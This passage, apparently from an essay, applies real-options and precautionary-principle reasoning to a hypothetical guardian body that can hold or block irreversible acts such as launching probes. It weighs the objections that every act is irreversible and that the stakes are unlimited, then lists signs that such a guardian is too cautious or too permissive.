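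The two models differ in what remains unclear after the decision. Miao and Wang's investor receives a known value on investing, so only waiting is ambiguous. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm still faces ambiguous profits after it builds a factory. Launching probes resembles building the factory, since doubts about the probes' value would remain after the launch. Destroying the last samples of a deadly virus is closer to Miao and Wang's case, because the result is fairly clear, while keeping the samples leaves it uncertain who might get hold of them.

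Miao and Wang also find that the value of waiting disappears when ambiguity is extreme. Someone who always expects the worst also expects any news to be bad, so they gain nothing by waiting for it. They act if the worst case is good enough and otherwise do not. A guardian that reasoned this way about everything would have no use for holds and would refuse most acts outright, because it would have no reason to expect reflection to change its mind.

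### "Every act is irreversible"

Fisher and Krutilla faced this objection when they first argued that irreversibility matters. It is more serious for a guardian with power over irreversible acts, because if every act is irreversible, that power covers every act.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that irreversibility matters only when the loss is also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it does not call for special precautions. The expected-regret formula also gives little weight to small permanent losses. If an act is certain to be irreversible but the possible loss is only 1, a 20 percent chance of rejection gives an expected regret of 0.2, which a gain of 1 easily outweighs. The charter should also set a minimum size of loss so that such cases never reach the guardian.

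How the act is described still matters. Applicants will say they want to launch one small probe, and opponents will say the launch commits the galaxy. The guardian can avoid much of this argument by asking which choices people would no longer have in fifty years if the act went ahead.

A harder part of the objection concerns losses that have no substitute. Sunstein points out that people who mourn a lost species mean that it was unique, not only that it was worth a lot of money. A single number for L leaves this out. The guardian could list such losses separately and explain in words why the benefits do or do not justify them. But it cannot treat them as automatic vetoes, because a person who dies waiting for a blocked medicine is also irreplaceable.

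### "The stakes are unlimited"

Taleb and colleagues argue that the harm from ruin is infinite because it continues forever. Any chance of ruin therefore carries infinite expected harm, so no finite benefit can make up for it and ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply.

A guardian that followed this argument would have to block nearly everything, because any new medicine or political party has some tiny chance of leading to ruin. The argument would also forbid the guardian to block anything, since a blocked act might have been the one that saved humanity. With infinite losses on both sides, the calculation cannot favor either. The argument also assumes that gains are finite, but a benefit that lasted forever would be infinite by the same reasoning.

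Taleb and colleagues try to avoid paralysis by reserving the precautionary principle for harm that could spread through a global system. They apply it to genetically modified crops but not in general to nuclear power, whose harm they consider more limited. They also treat some risks as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived natural variation for billions of years. These restrictions help, but they leave open what to do when both choices could lead to ruin. As Sunstein notes, cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks.

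The guardian can still compare the probabilities. The recallable probe has a 0.02 percent chance of doing irreversible harm. Suppose each year without probes adds a 0.01 percent chance of an equally permanent disaster that the probes would have prevented. After two years, the hold has created as much risk as it could remove, even if a verdict is certain to come. The size of the loss doesn't change this, because it counts equally on both sides. Vast stakes are therefore a reason to examine carefully the chances of ruin from acting and from blocking, but they don't show which is larger.

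### Signs of too much or too little caution

As the detector example showed, even a good guardian's holds can be mostly false blocks, so their share reveals little. Other patterns are more informative. These suggest too much caution:

- By the guardian's own figures, its holds cost more than the regret they are likely to prevent.
- It renews holds although nobody has learned anything and no result is due.
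- It asks for studies whose results could not change its decision.
- Applicants offer safer designs and still wait as long as before.
- Its accounts include the harm from acting but not the harm from waiting. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, counted the data that scientists would fail to collect as well as the risk of contamination, and found evidence that the quarantine rules might be too strict.

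These suggest too little:

- Acts prove harder to undo than the guardian predicted. If it has permitted 50 acts that it rated at a 0.1 percent chance of being irreversible, and two of them turn out to be, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, with a chance of about 0.1 percent.
- It accepts promises of reversibility that nobody has tested, such as a recall signal that no probe has ever obeyed.
- Many applications fall just below a threshold, or come from one group that has divided a large project into small ones.
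- It uses up most of its limit on total risk in the first few years and then asks for a higher one.
- It lets holds lapse because applicants are impatient, when a decisive result is only months away.

A guardian can show signs of being too cautious and too permissive at once, for example by delaying medicines for years while approving a series of small constitutional changes that together make its own rulers impossible to remove. Moving a single threshold up or down would correct one error and make the other worse. The guardian would have to find out which of its estimates are wrong and for which kinds of act.
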